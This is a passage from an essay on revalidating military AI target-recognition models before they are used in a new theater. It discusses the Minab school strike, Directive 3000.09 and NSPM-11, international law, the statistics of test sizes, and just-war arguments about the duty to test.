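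An accurate record would almost certainly have saved the school, since military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. More time might not have been enough, because the error had already gone unnoticed in several reviews. The site might have been struck even without Maven, since it was already in the database as a military target. The outdated record is therefore the best-supported cause. Haste and misplaced trust in Maven probably made people less likely to notice the error, but outsiders can't measure their effect without the full investigation.

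Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, held the military responsible, saying there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN body that received the report, saying it had "accomplished nothing for human rights", Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports.

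In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defense policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. By late November, the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings, ABC Color reported.

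### Checking records before a strike

A record becomes less reliable with age even if nobody made a mistake when creating it. Suppose that 0.5% of military sites become civilian each year. The chance that a site has changed within t years is

1 − 0.995ᵗ

This is about 3.4% after seven years, or 34 sites in a list of 1,000, and about 9.5% after 20 years. The real rate of change may be quite different, but an army could still use the date each record was last checked to decide which sites to examine first.

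Such checks need not take long. At 30 minutes per site, 50 analysts could compare 1,000 sites with current images and public maps in ten hours. Software could speed this up. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies.

These tools can be wrong too. A school may be missing from an online map, and a new wall may have nothing to do with a change of use. Commanders need to know which sources the software checked and how recent they were, or they may trust it to catch errors it can't detect, as some Central Command staff apparently did before Minab.

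Checking people is harder than checking buildings, because a current satellite image can show a playground but not whether a man belongs to Hamas. Analysts would need recent evidence of who uses a phone and what that person does. They would also need to check a new random sample whenever the threshold changed or many people moved.

A correct Lavender score can still lead to a wrongful strike if the address is out of date. +972 Magazine reports that Israeli forces sometimes bombed a home when the intended target wasn't there, because officers hadn't checked in real time. It also reports that software miscounted the civilians in each household. In a war that displaces whole neighborhoods, the target may have left and another family moved in.

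## Directive 3000.09: when a new environment requires new testing

An army that moves a recognition model to a new theater has to find out how often the model will be wrong there. The main US rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing, and new reviews when conditions change substantially, but it doesn't define a substantial change or set a maximum error rate.

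### What the 2023 text requires

The directive's testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, though their software may find and identify those targets first.

The rules apply only to weapons, so a decision-support platform such as the Maven Smart System probably falls outside them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

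| Situation | What the directive requires | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Before a weapon enters use | Realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts | How much confidence is "sufficient" |
| Changes to the system after its initial operational test | "Appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features still work | Which tests are appropriate |
| A change in the operational environment | Monitoring to identify when more testing is needed | Which changes need it, and how much |
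| An approved autonomous weapon whose algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" | A new review by senior officials before development and again before fielding | What counts as a substantial difference |
| Use by a commander | Use consistent with the weapon's design and testing | Whether a new theater is consistent with the old tests |

The third row is the closest the directive comes to a rule on new theaters. It requires the military to watch for changes that call for more testing, but it doesn't require a test before the first use in a new place. Officials who decide that a jungle is similar enough to a desert can use a desert-tested weapon there without more testing.

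The fourth row, which refers to "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons, also has a gap. If the Army ships an approved weapon, unaltered, to a new continent, one could argue either that the new environment is itself the modification or that an unmodified weapon needs no new review. The rule for commanders favors the first reading, since they would otherwise be using the weapon in conditions its tests never covered.

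Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt when it protects a base from missiles. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and monitoring, but three senior officials don't have to agree that the tests fit the place where the weapon will operate.

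In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't affect the separate section on testing, but it removes the requirement that reviewers confirm, before fielding, that someone will monitor changes in the environment and in the data the weapon receives. The Air Force program that failed after a change of sensor shows why that check is useful.

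The directive also requires steps to minimize failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It directs the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none.

### The order to rewrite it

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was therefore September 3.

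The memorandum aims in part to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for fielded systems to be robust, steerable and controllable, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* lists testing for security and reliability among the memorandum's requirements. An official could use the memorandum to defend retesting or to cut it, depending on whether they consider a local test an unnecessary barrier.

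A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Enemies would therefore have a reason to cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. He doubted that a 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis of these risks.

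Gallego asked six questions, including what would protect civilians in host nations and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm. He did not ask how the military would decide whether a weapon needed retesting in a new country. He wanted answers by June 26. About a week after he sent the letter, he had not received a reply, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

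Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the directive's drafters had made it adaptable to new technologies and that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. But armies notice more easily when a system misses a tank than when it wrongly marks a van as a target, so their interest in reliability does less to protect civilians than to prevent missed targets.

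The Pentagon had not published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one without releasing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing the change. Until a new directive is public, outsiders can't know whether it changes the rules on retesting.

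The revised doctrine makes those rules more important because it describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. If people check fewer of a model's marks individually, the military depends more on knowing the model's error rate beforehand.

Congress could write some rules into law. The Senate's defense policy bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests, NOTUS reports. The House passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiators still working on a final text.

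### Who would do the testing

The directive assigns much of the work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programs that build weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programs and directs how the military checks later changes.

In May 2025, Hegseth cut this office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called the eliminated work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The military services do much of the testing themselves, so the cuts didn't halve the number of tests. But fewer people outside the services can now ask whether test results from Arizona would hold in Poland.

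The directive expects the military to notice changes in the environment by monitoring deployed systems. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

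Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO also found the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April.

The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers who work closely with drone crews could learn about local problems sooner. But a commander who wants a weapon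 quickly would also control the people who decide whether it is ready, so someone outside the command should be able to see the test results.

Under a recent Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the services won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance. This was apparently the same memorandum, so its terms may have changed.

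Reusing an old review makes sense for the safe storage of explosives, which doesn't depend on the vehicles common in a theater. For recognition models, the military would have to count a new theater as a material change.

### British policy, Article 36 and the UN talks

Britain's policy covers more kinds of software than the American directive. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across British defense and throughout its life, so it would include a decision-support platform that only recommends targets. It requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. But it doesn't set an error rate or a number of local trials for a weapon entering a new theater.

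Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds Britain and the more than 170 other states that have joined the treaty. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't joined, but its own policy requires legal reviews, including when it modifies a weapon.

The article doesn't mention a weapon that moves to a new country. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises states to review a weapon again after modifying it. Neither text clearly covers an unmodified model whose error rate has risen because the traffic is different.

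Reviewers could close this gap by approving a weapon only for the conditions it was tested in. A lawyer can't judge from a weapon's error rate in a desert whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians in a city. If the approval covered only deserts, the army would have to submit new data before using the weapon in a city.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The experts had agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit a system's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. Such limits could confine a weapon to places where it has been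 reliable, but they don't establish when a state should test it again.

News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference ended on November 21 by giving the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations even objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

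The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. A weapon that nobody has tested under local conditions is arguably unpredictable there, however well it performed elsewhere. States would still have to agree on how much evidence they need to consider a weapon predictable enough.

### A written statement of tested conditions

None of these rules specifies how many local images a commander should test. Militaries could work that out using ordinary statistics and the experiments on radar, satellite and drone images.

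They would first need a record of what the old tests covered. Commanders must already use weapons consistently with their testing, which they can't do unless they know what it involved. For example, a statement for a drone's recognition model might read:

*Version 14, threshold 0.8. Tested in April and July over dry farmland and small towns, from 300 to 800 meters, with the standard daylight camera. Wrongly marked 2 of 3,000 civilian vehicles. Found 340 of 400 military vehicles. Not tested in snow, at night or on vehicles under trees.*

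The last sentence is as useful as the scores, because a unit arriving in January learns from it that nobody knows how well the model works in snow. A full statement would also include the kinds of civilian vehicles in the test and the proportion of military vehicles.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

A trigger is a change that takes the weapon outside the conditions in this statement. A unit should be able to observe it before the weapon makes any mistakes.

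| Change | Why the old result may not apply | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New terrain or season | The model may have relied on the old background | Test on local images |
| New sensor, altitude or viewing angle | Familiar objects look different | Test with the new sensor or view |
| New enemy equipment or camouflage | The model may miss targets, and retraining may add false alarms | Test on recent images of both military and civilian vehicles |
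| Different civilian traffic or enemy use of civilian vehicles | Precision may fall even if the images look familiar | Recount the traffic and test on local civilian vehicles |
| New model version or threshold | Any of the error rates may change | Repeat the existing tests before local use |

Civilian traffic is the easiest of these to overlook. An army will probably notice snow without being told to look for it, but it may not notice that families have returned to a town near the front and that most of the vans on the town's roads now belong to them.

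### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Some changes are hard to see, so engineers should also compare images from the new theater with those from the old test. The images don't need labels. One method is to train a second, smaller network to tell the two sets apart.

Suppose engineers have 1,000 images from each set. They train the smaller network on 800 from each and test it on the other 400 in total. If the sets don't differ, the network can only guess, and its score will be about 50%, with a standard deviation of

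√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points

A score of 55% or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

With enough images, however, the network will detect some difference between almost any two places, even if it is only the time of day. The size of the difference therefore matters more than its statistical significance. To judge that size, engineers can run the same comparison between pairs of sites where the recognizer worked well. If the network usually tells those sites apart 70% of the time, a score of 68% for the new theater is unremarkable, but 95% is a reason to stop and test.

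The comparison can show that a local test is urgent, but it can't replace the test. A recognizer may fail despite a low score, because the comparison can miss small details that affect recognition and can't detect concept shift. Nor does a high score prove that the recognizer will fail, since one network in the Navy and Air Force radar experiment still recognized most of the images flagged as unfamiliar.

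### How large the local test should be

Marking a civilian vehicle as military is the error most likely to put a civilian on a target list. Testers can measure how often this happens by running the complete system on local civilian vehicles and counting how many it marks as military.

Suppose it makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

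(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the earlier figures of 300 error-free vehicles for a 1% limit and 3,000 for 0.1%. If there are errors, the test has to be larger:

| Civilian vehicles wrongly marked | Vehicles needed to support 1% | Vehicles needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
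| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 775 | About 7,750 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they can add vehicles after every error until the result is good enough, they no longer have 95% confidence in it.

A larger test that allows a few errors can be a better choice than the smallest test, because it is less likely to fail a good model. A model with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has only a 74% chance of getting through 300 vehicles without an error. It has about a 99% chance of passing a test of 775 vehicles that allows up to three errors. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing either test.

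The right limit depends on the local traffic. Let π be the share of vehicles that are military, d the share of those that the model finds, and P the lowest precision the commander will accept. The model can then wrongly mark at most this share of civilian vehicles:

f = d × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

Suppose the model finds 95% of military vehicles and the commander wants 90% precision, a figure chosen only for illustration.

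| Military share of traffic | Highest acceptable error rate on civilian vehicles | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.6% | About 115 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.11% | About 2,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011% | About 28,000 |

A test on 300 vehicles might be enough for an armored front but would be far too small for a town. An army that can't collect 28,000 examples shouldn't let the model choose targets there by itself. It could still use the model to suggest places for analysts to look, if they have time to check each one.

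All these numbers assume independent trials. Suppose testers have 3,000 video frames, but they show only 60 vehicles, with 50 frames of each. If results for frames of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.8, the frames are worth about

3,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.8) ≈ 75 independent trials

A clean result would then support an error rate of about 4%, not 0.1%. The simplest solution is to count each vehicle once and film vehicles on different roads and days.

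A model can also do well overall but poorly on one kind of vehicle. If only 15 of the 300 civilian vehicles in a test are tractors and the model gets all 15 right, its error rate on tractors could still be as high as 18%. A model meant for use in farming country should be tested separately on tractors.

The local test also has to include people near vehicles. If the model misses 30 of 300 people, its miss rate is probably between 7% and 14%. Planners would then know that people may be in the street even when the model detects none.

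If two people each spend 30 seconds labeling the images of each vehicle, 3,000 vehicles take 50 hours of work, which ten people could finish in a day. Finding out what each vehicle really is may take longer. Labelers who see only the image that the model saw can make the same mistake as the model, so they need closer video or other evidence for doubtful vehicles.

### If every battle is a new environment

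Commanders could object that no two battles are alike. The light changes by the hour, smoke drifts in, and the enemy brings different trucks. If every such change required a new test, the army could never use the weapon.

The written statement addresses much of this objection. If the old test included smoke, evening light and several kinds of truck, another smoky evening doesn't require new testing. The word "substantially" in the directive also implies that minor differences don't require a new review. An army that wants fewer interruptions can test under a wider range of conditions beforehand, and each local test adds to that range.

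The objection is right, though, that nobody can list every difference in advance. The arithmetic for vehicles applies to places too. Suppose a model worked in all ten places where testers tried it, and those places were a random sample of the ones where it might be used. The 95% upper bound on the share of places where it fails would still be 26%. Lowering that bound below 5% would take 59 places without a failure. An army will rarely test in that many, so it can't rely on past success to rule out failure in the next place.

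A small first check can find the worst failures quickly. If a model's error rate on civilian vehicles has risen to 10%, it has about a 0.2% chance of classifying 60 of them correctly in a row. At the labeling speed above, 60 vehicles take about an hour of work. The check would catch a failing model before it harmed anyone, but a model that passes would still need the full test before anyone let it select targets alone.

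In an emergency, even an hour may be too long to wait. A commander could then use the weapon under tighter limits, such as having an operator confirm each target from other evidence or using it only in areas without civilians. This permission should expire after a few days unless local results support it, because residents bear the risk in the meantime. The 2023 directive's waiver for urgent military need has no expiry date.

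## The moral duty to revalidate before a new conflict

Directive 3000.09 leaves officials to decide whether a new theater needs new testing. If revalidation is a moral duty, officials must do it even when no regulation requires it.

The case for revalidation doesn't depend on the objections to autonomous weapons that occupy much of the philosophical debate. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examines three common ones: that these weapons leave nobody responsible for deaths, that they violate human dignity, and that they replace human agency with artificial agency. He finds that some of these arguments fail to show a moral difference between autonomous weapons and older ones. Even someone who accepts autonomous weapons in principle can think that an army must test one for a new theater before using it there. The same reasoning covers software that only recommends targets.

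Regan and Davidovic (2023) defend this duty in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, drawing on *jus ante bellum*, the part of just war theory that deals with preparing for war justly. In their view, a state may develop AI weapons to protect its people, but it must test them rigorously before deployment and repeat parts of that testing in a new operational environment. They reason that these systems tend to fail outside the circumstances they were built for, and that operators can find it hard to tell when this happens.

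### Better than soldiers, but where?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that these weapons could spare civilians better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that they don't have to be perfect, only better than soldiers, who often break the laws of war. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, goes further, arguing that states are obliged to deploy an autonomous weapon once it follows the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in control, such as a piloted drone.

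But any test of such a claim takes place in a particular environment. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which may jam less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and less often in a swamp than in a sandy desert. Its reliability depends on where soldiers use it as well as on how it is built. Similarly, if a weapon is compared with soldiers on open farmland, the result may not hold in other terrain.

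An average over many theaters can hide the problem. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 3 of every 100 civilian vehicles they assess in each of ten theaters, while a weapon wrongly attacks 1 in 100 in nine of them and 20 in 100 in the tenth. The weapon's average is 2.9 in 100, slightly lower than the soldiers' rate, but people in the tenth theater face nearly seven times as much risk from it as from soldiers.

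Soldiers also do worse in unfamiliar places. They may not know that local men carry rifles to weddings, and they may be frightened. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who assume that machines can't follow the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. If he is right, a commander can't take for granted that soldiers would do better in the new theater.

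This objection is sound, but it is a reason to test both the weapon and the soldiers. Suppose that on farmland a weapon wrongly attacks 1 in 100 civilian vehicles and soldiers wrongly attack 3 in 100, and that in a city the soldiers' rate doubles to 6. The army should still prefer the weapon if its rate rises to 4, but should prefer soldiers if it rises to 15. The commander can't know from the farmland test which of these will happen. Regan and Davidovic therefore want testers to compare a weapon with the available alternatives in different operational environments.

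There are some reasons to expect a model to adapt less well than soldiers. Soldiers can ask a shopkeeper what is going on, and most will understand a place better after a week. A model stays the same until engineers retrain it, and every copy makes the same mistakes. But soldiers in one unit can share a prejudice, and they get tired. We can't infer from these general points how large the difference will be in a particular theater.

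If nobody has tested whether a weapon works in a new theater, someone has to bear the burden of proof. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* places the burden on opponents of a ban when the question is whether the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and on supporters of a ban for other objections. It seems right to divide the burden similarly for a new theater. An army that wants to use a weapon there has the model, the engineers and the drones to film local roads, while the residents have none of these and can't show in advance that the weapon will fail.

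### Ignorance that a test could remove

A commander might truthfully say that nobody knew the model would mark milk trucks as rocket launchers, but whether that matters depends partly on why nobody knew. The philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger, but he would have if he had read his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act" because it caused his ignorance. Skipping a test that the military could reasonably have run is a similar act.

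The law of war also takes into account what attackers could have found out. Additional Protocol I requires them to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons as well as in verifying targets. Many states interpret "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The treaty doesn't mention model testing, but choosing a recognition model without checking whether it works where it will be used is hard to reconcile with the purpose of these rules.

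Ignorance excuses an army from revalidating only if it had no reason to suspect a problem or no reasonable way to look for one. Given how badly models have done after a change of sensor, background or season, an army can no longer claim it had no reason to suspect a problem. It also can't excuse itself by saying that the model gave no warning, since a model's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls.

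The objection that no representative data exist before a war starts is harder to answer. Nobody can film improvised armor before the enemy builds it, or know which roads refugees will take. Simulation is only a partial substitute, and Regan and Davidovic prefer data from actual conditions when the risks of deployment are especially high.

The data an army lacks before a war are mostly about the enemy. Satellites and tourists already photograph the region's buses, tractors, market stalls and people, so the army can estimate how often its model would mark civilian objects as military. That is the error that matters most for wrongful targeting, and the army can measure it even if it can't yet estimate how many enemy vehicles the model would find. The estimate will become less accurate as the war changes who is on the roads, so the army would need to repeat the test after the fighting starts.

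Collecting such data can be dangerous, because a state whose roads are being filmed by a rival may take it as preparation for an attack. Regan and Davidovic warn about a security dilemma of this kind, in which states frightened by another's weapons program deploy their own weapons without enough testing. Ordinary satellite archives and images of similar vehicles in friendly countries carry less of this risk. A friendly government that has invited the army in can supply images of its own roads.

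Whatever the army does, it will not know everything about how the model will perform in the new conflict. It can't be faulted for failing to learn what it had no way to learn, but the model is no safer for that, so the army has a reason to limit how it uses the weapon.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Testing takes time, and people may die in the meantime. The philosopher Vincent Müller argues in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that using autonomous weapons in war would probably reduce human suffering overall. If he is right, withholding a good weapon for a month also harms people, though nobody can identify them.

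Suppose that testing takes 30 days and that fighting without the weapon for that time costs 5 lives on average. If the model fails in the new theater, it will cause 40 wrongful deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Let p be the chance that it fails. If testing always catches a failure, it saves more lives than it costs when

40p > 5, so p > 12.5%

Real tests miss some failures. If a test catches a share c of them, the condition becomes

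p > 5 / (40c)

If a test catches 80% of failures, the chance of failure has to exceed 15.6% to justify the 30-day delay. If the test catches half, the chance has to exceed 25%. A test that catches fewer than one failure in eight doesn't justify the delay even if the model is certain to fail.

A test can also reject a good model. Suppose it does so 10% of the time, and that shelving a good model costs another 20 lives. With a test that catches 80% of failures, the army should wait only if

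32p > 5 + 2(1 − p), so p > 20.6%

The army also has to estimate p, the probability that a model will fail in a new theater. Maven's models did badly in the Philippines and at first in Ukraine, but these cases don't give a reliable rate because reporters hear about failures more readily than about moves that went smoothly. A military could get a better estimate from its own records. If it had moved similar models to twelve theaters and they had failed in four, a third would be a reasonable starting point for the next move.

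A shorter test is justified at a much lower chance of failure. If the 5 deaths are spread evenly over the 30 days, a one-day test would lead to about 0.17 expected deaths. Even if it detects only 80% of failures, it is worth doing once the chance of failure exceeds about 0.5%. An army that can't justify a month's delay may still have no good reason to skip a one-day test.

### Deaths caused and deaths not prevented

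The sums above count a civilian the army kills by mistake the same as a person it fails to save. Many philosophers think the two cases differ morally. Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. The driver may pass someone else who needs help, because stopping would mean losing the five, but may not run over a person lying in the road to reach the five in time.

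Suppose one death the army causes counts as much as w deaths it fails to prevent. The army should then wait when 40pcw > 5. The table shows the chance of failure above which testing is worth the delay.

| Weight on a death the army causes | Test catches every failure | Test catches 80% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (w = 1) | 12.5% | 15.6% | 25% |
| Twice as much (w = 2) | 6.3% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
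| Four times as much (w = 4) | 3.1% | 3.9% | 6.3% |

The very high weight that Foot's driver might suggest doesn't carry over to an army that fields an untested model, because Foot's driver can see the person in the road. The army is more like an ambulance driver speeding through fog. We let ambulances speed although they occasionally hit someone, so imposing a risk can't be as bad as knowingly running a person over. We would still expect the ambulance driver to slow down near a school.

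The threshold also depends on who would die during the delay. They might be soldiers, who have a duty to accept some risk to protect civilians, or residents of a shelled town, whom their own government has a special duty to defend. That government could reasonably give the residents' lives extra weight, which would raise the threshold again.

The army might also cause some of those deaths itself. Suppose it uses older artillery while it waits, and 3 of the 5 expected deaths are civilians killed by its shells. If deaths the army causes count double, the weighted total for the delay is 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 instead of 5. With a perfect test, the threshold is then 10%, compared with 6.3% when the army causes none of the 5 deaths but fails to prevent them. The distinction between causing and allowing deaths therefore gives less support to testing when the alternative weapon also kills civilians.

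Nobody can measure w, the weight of killing a civilian by mistake relative to failing to prevent a death, and people who otherwise agree may disagree about it. But a weight below 1 would mean that the mistaken killing is less serious, which is difficult to defend. So equal weighting is probably the least demanding assumption an army can justify when it decides whether to test.

### The people who bear the risk of learning

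A total death count also leaves out where the victims lived. When an army fields an unfinished model, residents of the first theater bear the risk of its mistakes. Engineers then correct those mistakes, so people in later theaters get a better model.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the use of autonomous weapons. For them, the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly, not how the lives saved and lost add up, because in the just war theory they start from, benefits to some people don't simply cancel wrongs to others. They also argue that the tolerance for malfunctions doesn't have to be zero.

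One way to apply their test is to ask what a resident of the first theater could accept. She could accept a weapon that sometimes malfunctions if it lowers her risk compared with how the army would otherwise fight. She has much less reason to accept one that raises her risk so that people in another country will be safer later.

Project Maven's team chose Somalia for its early trials partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. According to Shabibi, Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the reporter Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. Bot Mutiny quotes Manson's book as saying that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high."

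These remarks give a good reason to start in Somalia if they mean that fewer people were likely to get hurt there. They give a bad one if they mean only that mistakes there would cause less trouble for the Pentagon, because a Somali family has as much to lose as any other. It isn't clear from the published remarks which the team meant, though "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers", as Manson put it to Hendrix, sounds more like the second.

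The case against the trials is limited because the software only advised analysts, its first models had reportedly been trained on Somali footage, and there is no proof that a false detection led to a wrongful strike there.

An army can learn a good deal about new targeting software by running it in shadow mode, where nobody acts on the targets it marks, and it should do this before exposing residents to any risk from the software. Defenders of early trials can reply that a new weapon has to be used somewhere first, because otherwise nobody learns how to make it safer and people in later wars suffer as a result. When the army moves from shadow mode to a live trial, it should choose a place whose own people stand to gain from the trial, and it should record the mistakes.

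Somalia was a poor place to keep such records, since the US military confirmed very few of the civilian deaths that Airwars recorded there. Speaking to officials could also put residents in danger. Columbia Journalism Review describes a farmer who lost an uncle and a brother in a strike. Somali soldiers questioned him at the site, and he said that al-Shabaab fighters then tortured him as a suspected government informant. An army that doesn't find out whom its strikes have killed can't learn much from a trial about how to avoid killing civilians.

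The wish to learn how a weapon performs can also distort decisions about whether to enter a conflict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that because the capabilities of AI weapons are so uncertain, policymakers may look for conflicts in which to test them. The people living through such a conflict would have no reason to consider this fair.

### How strict the duty should be

The strictest version of the duty forbids a military from ever using a recognition model in a new theater before testing it there. This rule is easy to understand and hard to evade. But it would stop a ship's crew from using an untested system against an incoming missile in an empty sea, where the crew would probably die without it and a mistake would be unlikely to hurt anyone else. It also treats a model as either tested or untested, although every test leaves some conditions out.

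A proportionate duty requires more testing when a failure is more likely or would kill more people. This fits the reasons for testing better, but it depends on estimates by people who may want the weapon quickly. If they raise their estimate of the deaths caused by delay from 5 to 10, the probability of failure at which testing is required doubles from 12.5% to 25%, and few outsiders could show that the new estimate was wrong.

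The army can also start using the weapon under restrictions while still testing it. Regan and Davidovic recommend gradual deployment for many AI weapons, and cite a comparison with medical residents, who may do riskier work unsupervised as they gain experience. In a new theater, the army could limit where the weapon is used, which types of target it may attack, or what it may do without human confirmation.

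Suppose such limits preserve 60% of the weapon's benefit during the 30 days, so the lost benefit is 2 lives instead of 5. Suppose they also reduce the wrongful deaths from a failed model from 40 to 4. If deaths count equally and the test always catches a failure, the expected deaths are as follows.

| Chance that the model fails | Full use at once | No use until the test is done | Restricted use during the test |
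|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 8 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 32 | 5 | 5.2 |

With these numbers, restricted use results in the fewest deaths whenever the chance of failure is between about 6% and 75%. An army can therefore choose restrictions without estimating that chance precisely.

The figures depend on the restrictions working. An area without civilians may fill with refugees. A limit on target types doesn't help if the software mistakes a ferry for a warship. Human confirmation may add little because, as Regan and Davidovic note, software can shape how people understand a situation even when they make the final decision. The person needs other evidence, such as footage from a second camera, and enough time to look at it. If neither is available, the army should restrict the area or the targets instead.

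The best version of the duty probably combines these ideas. An army should briefly check how the weapon classifies local civilians and their vehicles, unless even that delay would lead to deaths. It should restrict the weapon until it completes a fuller test, and the size of that test should depend on how many people a failure could kill. If the army never runs the fuller test, the restrictions should stay.

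### When a state has no time

A state under invasion may have only hours before enemy columns reach a city. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a community facing imminent destruction may, in a "supreme emergency", override even the ban on attacking civilians. The state here needs a much narrower exception, one that lets it use a weapon against enemy forces before it knows how often it misidentifies civilians as combatants.

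It seems right to let an army use a weapon before fully revalidating it if the weapon is likely to make a real difference and nothing safer would do the job. An army that would otherwise lose a city has to consider the people who would die or live under occupation if the city fell. The emergency can justify a shorter test, but civilians near the front matter just as much as before. The army can still check the model on whatever footage it has, keep the weapon away from evacuation routes and continue testing while it fights. Engineers behind the front can often label images while others operate the weapon.

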